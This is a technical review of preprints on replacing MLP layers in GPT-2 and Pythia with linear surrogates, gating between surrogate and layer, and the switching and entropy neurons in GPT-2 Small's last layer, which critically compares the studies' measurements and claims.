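Balogh reads the skew as a sign that most MLP computations are close to linear, but it could also come partly from differences in how sensitive the loss is to error. A moderate error in one layer hardly changes the loss when the model already gives the next token a probability of 0.99, but can change it a lot when the probability is spread over several tokens. A layer that was equally nonlinear at every token would therefore still produce many tiny replacement losses and a few large ones. Separating the two explanations would require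 comparing replacement losses with fit residuals at the same tokens.

### A gate between the surrogate and the layer

If replacing the MLP layer does most of its harm at a few positions, it may be worth running the full layer only there. To choose between the layer and the surrogate at each position, Balogh trained a gate, a logistic regression on the layer's input x. The gate has one weight for each entry of x plus an offset, 1,025 parameters in total for GPT-2 Medium, and divides the input space along a single flat boundary. Balogh trained it on 25,000 to 50,000 positions, labeling those with replacement losses at or below the median as safe for the surrogate and the rest as needing the MLP layer. Larger gates, with up to 24,000 parameters, were not consistently better.

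In the GPT-2 models, the gates sent 25 to 56% of positions to the surrogate while raising perplexity by less than 1%. The average in GPT-2 Medium was 39.9%. The surrogate needs about an eighth of the layer's arithmetic, so at that average the gates would cut MLP computation by 35% (39.9% × 7/8) and, by Balogh's estimate, the computation of the whole forward pass by 21%. Nobody has measured a speed-up. The estimate also assumes that 23 layers are gated at once, but the preprint gives perplexity only for one gated layer at a time.

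The gates are poor judges of single positions. Given one position of each kind, they rank the safe one higher 54 to 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It is fair to ask whether they do anything useful. Sending a random 40% of positions to a surrogate that costs 2% should cost about 0.8%, which is also less than 1%. Balogh reports no random gate, but the figures for layer 0 are complete enough to estimate one, if we assume that the effects at different positions add up:

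| Layer 0 of | Surrogate everywhere | Share sent to surrogate | Random choice (estimate) | Trained gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | +1.77% | 53.5% | +0.9% | +0.43% |
| Pythia-160M | +16.9% | 18.0% | +2.9% | +1.57% |
| Pythia-410M | +9.5% | 34.9% | +3.2% | +1.29% |
| Pythia-1B | +27.1% | 8.2% | +2.0% | +0.13% |

The trained gates cost about half as much as random ones would, or less, so x does carry some information about where the full layer is needed. (How much of that information comes from the token and how much from its context is a separate question.)

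In 4 of the 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium, the gated model was slightly better than the original. The largest gain, 0.10% at layer 9, is too small to rely on. The spread of replacement losses at layer 12 implies a standard error of at least 0.09% when the surrogate is used everywhere in a 12,000-token test, and each layer's result is the best of four gates.

### A good fit can still be expensive

Perplexity cost depends on how far the surrogate's output is from the layer's, and also on how strongly the later layers react to the difference. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, measured the fit and the cost separately. The models were GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and llama-160m, a small model with the Llama architecture, and all three have 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. The table shows R², the share of the variance in a layer's output that an exact least-squares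 map explained on held-out tokens from WikiText-2:

| Layer | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-160M | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
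| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The middle layers of GPT-2 Small are strongly nonlinear by this measure. This is hard to reconcile with Balogh's remark that a linear map captures over 96% of the MLP layer's effect in middle layers. The 96% appears to be 100% minus a perplexity increase of up to 4%, which doesn't measure how much of the layer's output the map reproduces.

A linear map's R² is a poor guide to how much perplexity rises when the map replaces an MLP layer. At layer 0 of llama-160m, the map has an R² of 0.96, but it raised perplexity by 76 points from a base of about 41. At layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, R² is only 0.79, but perplexity rose by just 2.6 points from a base of about 64. Whipp suggests that the residual stream is especially sensitive to small errors made early on.

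A linear map can also have a high R² while fitting only a small part of the output. R² gives more weight to output dimensions with high variance, and in an early layer of GPT-2 Small, one dimension has about 100 times the median variance. In layer 2, the linear map has an R² of 0.996 overall but only 0.16 on the median dimension, and a map with a single output direction has nearly the same overall R². In layer 0 of Pythia-160M, the overall R² is lower, at 0.92, but the map fits many more dimensions well, with a median R² of 0.89.

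The linear map's error is not simply quadratic. When Whipp added a low-rank quadratic term to the linear fit, R² typically rose by less than 0.01 and never by more than 0.13. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025), by contrast, reports that quadratic approximations explained over 95% of the variance in small image classifiers. A full quadratic might do better than Whipp's low-rank term.

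The exact figures need caution because they vary with how the linear map is fitted and tested. Layer 10 of GPT-2 Small scores 0.67 in the table, 0.74 with twice as many tokens and 0.43 in a cross-validation. The fitting method matters even more. At layer 1, a linear layer trained by gradient descent for 3,000 steps reached only 0.25, while the exact solution reaches 0.95. The two studies roughly agree on the effect of replacing layer 2 of Pythia-160M, where Balogh's +117.9% comes to about 53 points and Whipp's figure is 56. They disagree on layer 0, where Balogh's figure is about 8 points and Whipp's is 52. Neither preprint explains the difference.

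### Were some nonlinear layers harmful?

Balogh goes further and claims that the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 Medium were "actively harmful". In the first experiment behind this claim, Balogh replaced the layers one at a time, from layer 12 outwards, and fine-tuned the rest of the model for 50 steps after each replacement. Compared with the original model, perplexity was 8.8% lower with one layer replaced, 9.3% lower with two, the same with five, and 71.9% higher with twelve.

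The early gains could come entirely from the fine-tuning. GPT-2's training data left out Wikipedia, so a little training on Wikipedia text improves its perplexity on that text, whatever other changes are made to the model. Whipp reports that fine-tuning layer 1 of GPT-2 Small for 200 steps, with its nonlinearity intact, lowered perplexity by 20.7 points. With the same training, the linear replacement ended only 6.9 points below the original model.

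Balogh ran a similar control in a larger experiment on layers 10 to 13, with 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on fresh text from WikiText-103. Some versions were also tested on LAMBADA, a set of passages from fiction:

| Version of GPT-2 Medium | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Four layers replaced, no fine-tuning | +17.9% | +36.7% |
| Four layers replaced, fine-tuned | −10.2% | +38.6% |
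| The same, with continued training | −13.5% | not reported |
| No layers replaced, fine-tuned | −14.8% | not reported |
| Four layers gated, fine-tuned | −17.3% | +19.7% |

Plain fine-tuning did slightly better than replacing the nonlinear layers and continuing training. This suggests the layers were not harmful, since removing them should otherwise have helped.

The gated version, which restored the MLP layers, did better than the control, with a perplexity of 19.0 against about 19.6. After the first round of fine-tuning, Balogh froze the model and trained only new gates, with 262,000 parameters in total, to blend each surrogate's output with that of its MLP layer. The surrogate received 64% of the weight on average. The mixture did somewhat better than the MLP layers alone, but this doesn't mean the MLP layers are harmful. The control had no gates or surrogates, and Balogh reports no repeated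 runs, so the gain may come from the extra parameters or from chance.

Linearisation had already raised perplexity on LAMBADA by 36.7% before any fine-tuning, twice the rise on WikiText. The increase shrank to 23.7% after 200 steps of fine-tuning and then grew again. The surrogates, which Balogh had fitted to Wikipedia, probably worked badly on fiction, and fine-tuning probably corrected some of this error at first and then made perplexity worse. Balogh's preprint attributes the worse perplexity to fine-tuning on Wikipedia text and not to linearisation, but that does not explain the rise before fine-tuning.

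If so, the single-layer results may understate how much replacing a layer degrades the model on other kinds of text, since they were measured on the corpus used to fit the surrogates. Whipp found that R² follows nearly the same pattern across layers on Wikipedia, *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles, with correlations of at least 0.95. But Whipp fitted new maps for each corpus, so this shows that the same layers are easy to fit on all three, not that a map fitted on one corpus works on another.

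### Costs grow faster than the number of layers

Replacing several layers at once raises perplexity more than the single-layer results suggest. If replacing each of layers 10 to 13 raised perplexity by 2.5% and these increases compounded, the total would be 10.4%, but the measured increase was 17.9%. The same calculation gives 34% for layers 4 to 15, but when Balogh replaced all twelve, perplexity rose by 246%, and 300 steps of fine-tuning reduced the increase only to 72%. The single-layer results come from a different part of the corpus and from shorter or longer stretches of text, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

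A likely reason is that each surrogate is fitted on the inputs its layer receives in the intact model. After several replacements, the later surrogates receive inputs that already contain errors, and fewer intact layers remain to correct them. Deleting blocks has a similar effect. In *No Free Swap*, deleting two blocks of GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by 11.8%, and deleting three raised it by 22.3%.

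*Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more drastic test. Replacing GELU with a straight line throughout Falcon-7B reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the last word of LAMBADA passages from 75% to zero. Replacing the activation function with a line is cruder than fitting a linear surrogate to the whole layer, so this result does not estimate how accurate a model would be with twelve or more layers replaced by good surrogates.

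Fitting a separate line to each neuron, over the range where most of its inputs fall, worked much better. About 65% of a neuron's inputs lie within a fifth of its total range. When an input falls outside the fitted range, a small predictor flags the neuron and the model computes it exactly. With 70% of the MLP parameters saved this way, perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 6.6 to 7.3 for Falcon-7B and from 17.4 to 39.9 for GPT-2 XL. In Falcon, at least, the rare inputs seem to account for most of the damage from linear approximation, as one would expect if the layers have an ordinary regime and some exceptions.

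### Replacing whole blocks

After reporting linearity scores near 0.99, Razzhigaev and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring blocks with linear maps trained to imitate them. Perplexity rose less than when they only deleted the blocks. However, the residual connection inflates those scores, so a successful replacement may mean only that the block added little to the residual stream.

They also found that linearity scores fell during pretraining in every model with public checkpoints, so training seems to make blocks less linear. Training a 650-million-parameter model with a penalty that happened to lower its linearity raised its average on a set of language tests from 43.3 to 46.1. Neither result isolates the MLP layer, but both are evidence against a general claim that models would perform better if they were more linear. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) has since applied the score, including a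 version without the residual connection, to models that also process images.

*ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025) removed a run of consecutive blocks from newer models and compensated with one linear map, fitted to a small sample of text. With a quarter of Llama 2 7B removed, the average benchmark score was 92.5% of the original without retraining. Some tests had larger losses, such as a fall from 71.3 to 59.4 on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. At higher compression, the model needed retraining.

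Their map acts on the output of the last MLP layer before the removed blocks. That layer stays nonlinear, and the residual connection carries the rest of the vector past the map. The result shows that some blocks are nearly redundant, but gives little evidence about whether the MLP layers inside them were linear. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025) comes closer to replacing single layers, but it mainly targets attention layers.

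### Gated layers

Llama, Qwen and many other recent models use gated MLP layers, which multiply two projections of the input:

MLP(x) = W_out·(σ(W_gate·x) ⊙ (W_up·x)),

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Even if σ were a straight line, the product would still be quadratic in x. Hu and colleagues therefore can't merge the weights into one matrix as they do with Falcon. For Llama-2-7B, their method would multiply the number of parameters by 254.

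A least-squares surrogate can still be fitted to a gated layer, since the fit needs only the layer's inputs and outputs. Of Whipp's three small models, llama-160m, which has gated layers, has the highest R² at layers 0 and 3, but from layer 4 on its R² is always below Pythia's. Whipp also tried two layers of TinyLlama, a gated model with 1.1 billion parameters, and R² was only 0.04 to 0.07. The surrogate predicted the median output dimension worse than that dimension's own average would, which suggests that the fit itself had gone wrong. Replacing a layer with its surrogate still raised perplexity by only 2.9 to 5.1 points from 19.8, or 15 to 26%. Replacing a layer that the surrogate barely fits can therefore raise perplexity less than replacing the well-fitted first layer of llama-160m.

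These tests are small or partial. A survey of single MLP layers in a current gated model with at least 7 billion parameters would give much better evidence on whether the GPT-2 results generalize.

### Why do GPT-2 and Pythia differ?

Balogh suggests that the layout of the block is the cause. Pythia's MLP layers run in parallel with attention and can't use its output from the same block, so they may have to do more nonlinear computation themselves. The models also encode token positions differently, which Balogh names as a second possible cause. Neither explanation has been tested.

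Whipp's fits cast doubt on the first explanation. Averaged over the 12 layers, R² is 0.79 in Pythia-160M and 0.57 in GPT-2 Small, so Pythia's layers are more linear by this measure, although replacing them harms the model more. The averages give extra weight to a few output dimensions, but they suggest that the difference in harm comes partly from how errors affect the rest of the model. The block Jacobians in *No Free Swap* show that the later blocks of Pythia-410M stretched some directions several times more than those of GPT-2 Medium. This is consistent with the second explanation, which is also untested.

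Llama-160m is a further problem for the layout explanation. It uses the same order as GPT-2, attention first and then the MLP layer, but replacing several of its early layers degrades it severely. Its gated layers and training also differ from GPT-2's, so this result shows only that GPT-2's order does not guarantee low degradation. The layout also cannot explain the differences within the Pythia family. Replacing layer 0 causes degradation of 16.9%, 9.5%, 27.1% and 513%, in order of increasing model size, and Balogh's "sharp threshold" between the last two is based on a single model.

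Whipp concludes that linearity is learned and does not follow from the architecture, because GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M are the same size and both use GELU. Size and activation function therefore can't be the whole explanation, but layout or position encoding could still contribute, since the models differ in both, as well as in training data.

Separating these causes would require training models that differ in only one of them. *No Free Swap* did this for position encoding while studying a related question, whether layers can be swapped. Models with GPT-2's type of encoding had seemed to behave differently from those with Pythia's, but in the controlled runs the encoding mattered less than the distance between the layers and the length of training.

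## Which tokens switch the MLP layers of GPT-2 Small?

Replacing an MLP layer with a linear map does much of its harm at a few tokens, but the replacement loss does not show what happens inside the layer at those tokens. Balogh's *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, a preprint from March 2026, investigates this by examining which neurons fire. It covers all twelve MLP layers of GPT-2 Small on about 500,000 tokens of WikiText-103, but most of its evidence comes from the last, layer 11.

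### Eight neurons in layer 11

Seven neurons in this layer (numbers 2, 1245, 1831, 2361, 2460, 2600 and 2928) fire on most tokens. Neuron 2123 fires on only 11.3% of tokens, mainly those on which few of the seven fire. Balogh calls the seven "consensus" neurons and neuron 2123 an "exception handler". The table sorts tokens by how many of the seven fire. Its last two columns come from an experiment in which Balogh removed the layer's output.

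| How many of the seven fire | Share of tokens | Neuron 2123 fires | Mean output length | Perplexity with the layer | Rise without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194.1 | 5.4 | +43.3% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 155.5 | 7.3 | +32.6% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126.1 | 12.2 | +31.6% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102.4 | 20.3 | +26.7% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 88.6 | 19.5 | +19.1% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82.3 | 39.1 | +17.6% |
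| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76.2 | 49.3 | +14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70.0 | 39.5 | +10.1% |

From the bottom row to the top row, neuron 2123's firing rate rises from 0.5% to 94.7%, and the average length of the layer's output vector rises from 70 to 194. Only about 10% of tokens are in the three rows where neuron 2123 fires on more than half of the tokens.

Every neuron in an MLP layer computes its value directly from x, so the eight neurons can't influence one another, and the pattern has to come from their input weights. For example, if the seven have positive weights along some direction in x and neuron 2123 has a negative one, moving x far enough in the opposite direction will switch the seven off and neuron 2123 on. Balogh compares the seven to voters and neuron 2123 to a display that counts their votes, but neuron 2123 doesn't receive the outputs of the other seven.

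### How much comes from firing rates alone?

Balogh's "mutual exclusivity" of 95.7% is for neuron 2123 and a neuron that fires on 78.3% of tokens. Two independent neurons with firing rates p and q would score

(p + q − 2pq) / (p + q − pq).

With p = 0.113 and q = 0.783, this is 89%, so most of the 95.7% comes from pairing a neuron that rarely fires with one that usually does.

The gradient in the table is much stronger evidence, because neuron 2123 would fire on 11.3% of tokens in every row if it were independent of the seven. The seven are also far from independent of each other. Balogh counted 11,358 tokens out of 500,000 on which all seven were off. They fire on about 75% of tokens on average, so if they were independent, there would be at most about 35 such tokens.

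None of 1,000 random sets of neurons produced a comparable gradient, and the gradient disappears when the network has untrained weights. With so many tokens, the gradient is unlikely to be due to chance. Balogh found the eight neurons by searching the layer, while each random set was a single draw, so the first control shows that the pattern is unusual but not that it is the strongest one in the layer. The untrained control is even easier to pass, because the neurons have independent random weights and any eight of them should fire almost independently. It does show that the pattern comes from training.

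### Function words or paragraph breaks?

According to the March preprint, the tokens on which none of the seven neurons fire are function words such as "a", "the" and "to". The tokens on which neuron 2123 fires most often are function words, prepositions and punctuation. These are among the most common tokens in English, so they would rank near the top of almost any raw count.

Balogh's comparison of firing patterns is more informative. It uses the eight neurons whose firing rates differed most between tokens with higher and lower fit residuals (only one of them, neuron 2600, belongs to the group of seven). One pattern, with neuron 2821 on and the other seven off, was 41 times as common among the higher-residual tokens as among the lower-residual ones. It occurs on words like "a", "and", "is" and "had". The pattern with neuron 2600 also on occurs on "he", "she" and "it", and was 14 times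 as common among the higher-residual tokens. This links function words to larger residuals, although the grammatical labels are Balogh's own reading of the examples.

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, April 2026), a follow-up on the same layer, reports almost the opposite. It finds that paragraph breaks and rare word fragments make up 27% of the tokens where none of the seven neurons fire, while punctuation and function words dominate the tokens where all seven do.

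The two papers disagree partly because they define firing differently. The March preprint counts a neuron as firing if its output exceeds 0.1, but the follow-up counts it if the output's absolute value exceeds 0.1. GELU's output lies between −0.1 and its minimum of −0.17 when z is between about −1.5 and −0.25, so the follow-up's rule also counts neurons that are mostly switched off. Under this rule, the seven neurons fire on 84% of tokens on average, and none of them fires on 206 of 204,800 tokens (0.1%), compared with 2.3% in the March preprint.

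Neuron 2123 is harder to explain. It fires on 70.9% of tokens under the new rule, and Balogh brings the rate back to 11.3% by raising the neuron's threshold to 1.0. Both preprints could be right if most tokens gave this neuron a slightly negative output, but the follow-up also reports a large cluster of outputs near 0.3, which the March rule would also have counted as firing.

The two groups also differ in how predictable the next token is. In the March preprint, removing the layer from the tokens where none of the seven neurons fire gave a perplexity of 7.7, which is a geometric mean probability of 1/7.7, or 13%, for the correct token. The average probability of the model's top guess must be at least that high. The follow-up reports an average of only 5.7% for the top guess before the layer acts, so the two preprints must be describing different mixtures of tokens.

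The March preprint attributes the low perplexity of these tokens to function words, whose next token it calls highly predictable. That seems wrong, since many nouns and adjectives can follow "the". Paragraph breaks would explain it better, because WikiText has a regular layout of headings and blank lines. For now, we can say that function words, paragraph breaks and word fragments all occur in the exceptional group, but their shares depend on the firing rule. A function word can apparently fall into either group.

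Balogh also suggests that neuron 2123 fires when a token's meaning is ambiguous. The follow-up tested a related idea with 15 pairs of sentences such as "After the dog scratched the vet took off the muzzle", where "the vet" at first looks like the object of "scratched". The other sentence in this pair uses "struggled", which removes the ambiguity. Neuron 2123 averaged 0.102 in one condition and 0.105 in the other, so it did not appear to respond to this kind of ambiguity, though 15 pairs could only have revealed a fairly large difference.

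### What happens when the layer is removed

Balogh set layer 11's output to zero for the tokens in one row at a time. The layer is in the last block, so removing its output at one token can't affect predictions at any other. Perplexity rose by 43.3% where none of the seven neurons fired and by 10.1% where all seven did.

Much of the total increase in loss still comes from ordinary tokens. When each row is weighted by its number of tokens, the rows with at least five of the seven firing account for about 61% of the increase, and the rows with at most two firing account for about 19%.

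Zeroing a layer measures its importance, not its nonlinearity. In the toy layer, zeroing the output at x = 3 removes a value of 5, which the line x + 2 would reproduce exactly. Testing whether the exceptional tokens need the nonlinearity would require substituting the linear surrogate in each row and comparing the result with the intact layer, which Balogh does not report. The fit residual can't answer the question either, because Balogh doesn't divide it by the length of the output, which is 2.8 times as great in the top row as in the bottom one.

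Balogh also claims that the layer is slightly harmful where all seven fire, because the correct token's probability is on average 0.85 times what it would be without the layer. But removing the layer from the same tokens raises their perplexity by 10.1%. Both can be true because perplexity depends on the logarithm of the probability, so a large relative gain on an unlikely token can outweigh a small relative loss on a likely one. For example, if the layer changes the probabilities of two correct tokens from 0.9 and 0.01 to 0.8 and 0.03, their average falls from 0.455 to 0.415, but perplexity improves from 10.5 to 6.5.

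"Harmful" is misleading because training rewards this trade. In the follow-up, when all seven fired, the layer also moved the correct token to the top of the ranking in 7,674 cases and removed it from the top in 3,530. Balogh nevertheless suggests skipping the layer on such tokens to save computation and improve predictions, but the March ablation suggests this would worsen perplexity on those tokens.

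Removing neuron 2123 alone changes perplexity by less than 0.1% in every row, and forcing it on where all seven fire has no measurable effect. Balogh concludes that the neuron indicates the layer's state but does not control it. The follow-up extends the group around neuron 2123 to 20 neurons, and removing all of them raises perplexity by 2.1%. Removing the whole layer raises perplexity by 16.9% in the March tests, so most of the layer's effect must come from other neurons.

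### Neuron 2123 may regulate confidence

Neuron 2123 had appeared in the literature before, under a different description. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied six "entropy neurons" in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, and neuron 2123 is one of them. (Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.)

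After the last block, GPT-2 normalises the residual vector and multiplies it by an output matrix to get a score for each possible next token. About a dozen of the vector's 768 directions have almost no effect on the scores. Entropy neurons have large output weights that lie almost entirely along these directions. When an entropy neuron lengthens the residual vector, the normalisation shrinks the vector's other components, so the scores move closer together and the prediction becomes less certain. A neuron that shortens the vector has the reverse effect. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes both kinds, including an opposed pair in GPT2-small-a, a separately trained model of the same size.

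Stolfo and colleagues name five of their six neurons, and four of those five (584, 2123, 2378 and 2910) are among the 20 that Balogh's follow-up groups around neuron 2123. By chance, one would expect an overlap of 0.03 neurons. Neither of Balogh's preprints cites the earlier study.

This could explain why the neurons that make the layer's output so long at exceptional tokens have so little effect on the model's predictions. In the follow-up, five neurons including 2123 account for 54% of the output's length on these tokens, but removing them raises perplexity by only 0.2%. Balogh interprets their output as a push towards function words. If that output lies mostly in directions that barely affect the scores, a list of the words whose scores the neurons raise most may reflect only tiny differences in score.

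It also raises a problem for Balogh's method of finding neurons. When an entropy neuron that rarely fires does fire, it adds a long vector to the output, and a linear surrogate will usually miss much of that vector. A search for neurons that fire where the fit residual is large will therefore favour entropy neurons, whether or not their nonlinearity matters to the prediction.

The seven neurons may belong to the same mechanism. According to the follow-up, neuron 2123's output direction has a cosine of 0.838 with the average direction of the seven. If neuron 2123 writes only to directions that have almost no effect through the output matrix, then at least 0.838², or 70%, of the squared length of that average must also lie in those directions. The alternation would then partly be a switch between neurons that write in much the same direction. This calculation combines results from two studies,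 so it needs a direct check.

The two accounts disagree about when neuron 2123 is active. Balogh describes it as a sign that the model does not yet know what is going on. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the same 100-token passage twice in a row, which makes the second copy easy to predict. Neuron 2123's average activation changed substantially on the second copy, and it dropped when they disabled an attention head that detects repetition. So the neuron seems to become more active when the next token is easy to predict, which agrees with the perplexity of 5.4 in the top row of the March table.

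Layer 11 must do more than change the model's confidence, though. Where none of the seven fire, it moves the correct token up 34 places in the ranking on average, which uniformly rescaling the scores could not do.

Balogh's ablation could be repeated on a version of GPT-2 Small without normalisation. If the gap between the rows were much smaller there, normalisation would account for much of the original gap. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, made such a model by replacing the normalisation with a linear map and fine-tuning the model to compensate. When they did the same to GPT-2 Medium, three entropy neurons no longer affected the loss. Fine-tuning could have changed other things, so the comparison would need their control model, which had the same training but kept its normalisation.

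### The other eleven layers

In every layer, the March preprint repeats the search for a rarely firing neuron, others that alternate with it, and a "gateway" neuron that is on in most of the firing patterns typical of higher-residual tokens.

| Layer | Mean fit residual | Rarely firing neuron | Neurons alternating with it | Gateway neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.9 | 2053 (9% of tokens) | 1 | none |
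| 1 | 8.2 | none | none | 2882 |
| 2 | 11.4 | none | none | 2380 |
| 3 | 11.7 | none | none | 746 |
| 4 | 11.9 | none | none | none |
| 5 | 13.9 | none | none | none |
| 6 | 16.0 | none | none | none |
| 7 | 19.2 | 1990 (8%) | 1 | 690 |
| 8 | 22.8 | 589 (27%) | 3 | 2406 |
| 9 | 28.1 | 1999 (15%) | none | 2523 |
| 10 | 35.9 | 1858 (20%) | 3 | none |
| 11 | 44.1 | 2123 (10%) | 7 | 2821 |

Balogh divides the layers into three phases: single gateway neurons in layers 0 to 3, no clear structure in layers 4 to 6, and alternating groups in layers 7 to 11. The table fits this division only loosely. Layer 0 looks more like layer 7 than its neighbours, and layer 9 has no alternating group. Balogh still counts layer 9 among six layers with the structure and reports a perfectly steady gradient in all of layers 7 to 11. The layer 7 result means little because one alternating neuron gives only two rows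 to compare, and any difference between two rows counts as a steady gradient.

The follow-up makes a narrower claim. Balogh now finds the structure only in layer 11 and suggests that it forms in the last layer because that is the last chance to adjust the prediction. The evidence is a measure of overlap, the number of tokens on which two neurons both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. (This is one minus the exclusivity score.)

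| Layers | Firing rate of the rarely firing neuron | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 6–15% | 0.06–0.16 |
| 4–6 | 12–15% | 0.13–0.18 |
| 7–9 | 25–36% | 0.26–0.36 |
| 10 | 38.5% | 0.38 |
| 11, automatic search | 10.9% | 0.12 |
| 11, neurons already known | 11.3% | 0.998 |

The automatic search missed the known structure in layer 11, where its highest overlap was only 0.12, so its finding nothing in the other layers is weak evidence that nothing is there. In every row except the last, the highest overlap is also nearly equal to the firing rate of the rarely firing neuron. Pairing such a neuron with one that is almost always on would produce this overlap even if the two were unrelated.

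High firing rates may also partly explain the overlap of 0.998. The five neurons involved fire on 90 to 100% of the tokens where neuron 2123 is strongly active. If Balogh measured the overlap on those tokens, two independent neurons that each fired on 99.9% of them would also have an overlap of 0.998.

The March preprint looks for neurons that replace one another, and reports such alternating groups in layers 7, 8 and 10. The follow-up does not refute this, because it looks for neurons that fire together instead. The last layer's neurons write directly to the final normalisation, which is an independent reason to expect that layer to behave differently. But entropy neurons do not rule out other kinds of switching in earlier layers.

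### Larger and smaller models

Balogh also tested layer 11 of GPT-2 Medium and layer 35 of GPT-2 Large, and reports that the pattern does not replicate cleanly. In GPT-2 Medium, neuron 2123 fired on about 2% of tokens regardless of how many of the seven fired. In GPT-2 Large, its firing rate rose from 1.6% with none of the seven firing to 10.1% with three, the opposite of the trend in GPT-2 Small.

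These tests provide very little evidence, because Balogh reused the neuron numbers from GPT-2 Small. The numbering of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, since shuffling them along with their input and output weights doesn't change the function the layer computes. Neuron 2123 in one model therefore has no special relation to neuron 2123 in another. On about 58% of tokens in both larger models, none of the supposed consensus neurons fired, so they were not playing the same role as in GPT-2 Small. Balogh acknowledges the problem in an appendix and leaves a proper search for later.

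The March preprint also suggests that sharp switches may be necessary only in narrow layers, which have too few neurons for smoother alternatives. The failed replications are not evidence for this, because a wider layer could contain the same pattern in neurons with different indices. In GPT-2 Medium, a better place to start would be the last layer (23), where Baroni and colleagues identified neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 as the three main entropy neurons. The follow-up also predicts that deeper models will have the pattern in their last layer, but does not test this.

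Research on entropy neurons offers some indirect support for that prediction. Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in the last layers of GPT-2 Medium, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and several larger models. In the Pythia models, only 30 to 40% of the neurons' effect passed through the final normalisation, compared with about 80% in GPT-2 Small. These results show that this type of neuron is common, but they don't show that seven other neurons alternate with it.

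No independent replication of the alternating neurons has turned up so far. The closest work on a model as small as Pythia-70M examines predictions from the current token alone. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) kept a small share of a model's weights and set the rest to zero, apart from the embeddings and normalisation. They trained the choice of weights to imitate how often one token follows another. In Pythia-70M, the resulting losses correlated at 0.96 with those of a simple table of token pairs. Across the models they studied, the remaining weights were most concentrated in the first MLP layer.

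This makes the first layer a natural place to look for token-specific switching, but it isn't evidence of switching, because a single linear map could also treat each token differently. The first layer also depends on more than the current token. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) identifies first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small that respond to the surrounding text, including one that distinguishes American from Commonwealth English.

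A model with one MLP layer, such as GELU-1L, would be a useful next test. Because that layer is both the first and the last, it handles the raw tokens and also writes directly to the final normalisation. Repeating the search from scratch, using relative residuals and substituting the linear surrogate on each group of tokens, would show whether alternating neurons can arise without earlier MLP layers processing the input.

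## Are the regimes discrete, and does the token or its context set them?

Balogh's two preprints from March 2026 seem to disagree about what makes a token exceptional. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* links large fit residuals in GPT-2 Small to function words and argues that a few neurons act as switches. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* studies GPT-2 Medium and concludes that knowing the token does not help predict where the model needs the nonlinearity.

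### Predicting the replacement loss from the token

For the second preprint, Balogh computed 13 features for each of 50,000 tokens, including its frequency, part of speech and whether it is a word fragment. Together, the features explained 0.2% of the variance in replacement loss in layer 1 of GPT-2 Medium, 1.3% in layer 12 and 0.8% in layer 23. The correlation between being a function word and replacement loss was 0.002 in layer 1 and 0.05 in layer 23.

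Thirteen features describe a token only roughly, since "dog" and "cat" would score nearly the same on most of them. One feature, the entropy of the model's prediction, also depends on the context, so the result is evidence against some simple contextual predictors too.

Part of the replacement loss can't be predicted from the token or its context, because it depends on which token comes next. Suppose the surrogate makes "France" less likely and "Spain" more likely. The replacement loss is then positive if the text continues with "France" and negative if it continues with "Spain", even though the MLP layer's input is the same in both cases. Averaging the loss over all possible next tokens, weighted by the full model's probabilities, would remove this noise and give the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's and the surrogate's predictions. Token features may or may not explain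 much more of this average than of the loss itself.

A more direct test is to list the tokens with high losses in one text and check their losses in another. In layer 12, Balogh found 221 tokens that occurred at least ten times in one part of WikiText-103 and had an average replacement loss above 0.05.

| Second text | Listed tokens found | Still above 0.05 | Correlation of average losses |
|---|---|---|---|
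| Another part of WikiText-103 | 149 | 31.5% | 0.041 |
| LAMBADA (fiction) | 100 | 22.0% | −0.062 |

The average loss for "side" fell from 0.42 to 0.08 on LAMBADA, and the average for "on" fell from 0.37 to 0.06. In the other part of WikiText, 26.8% of the listed tokens had a negative average, so the model did better with the surrogate for them.

The lists are clearly useless for deciding when to skip the layer, but they would also transfer badly if tokens did have stable differences that ten observations were too few to measure. At layer 12, 5% of the losses are 0.45 or more, so the standard deviation is at least about 0.1 and the standard error of an average over ten observations is at least 0.03. The overall average is about 0.02. An ordinary token can therefore get onto the list if its average comes out just one standard error too high, and that average will usually fall in the next text.

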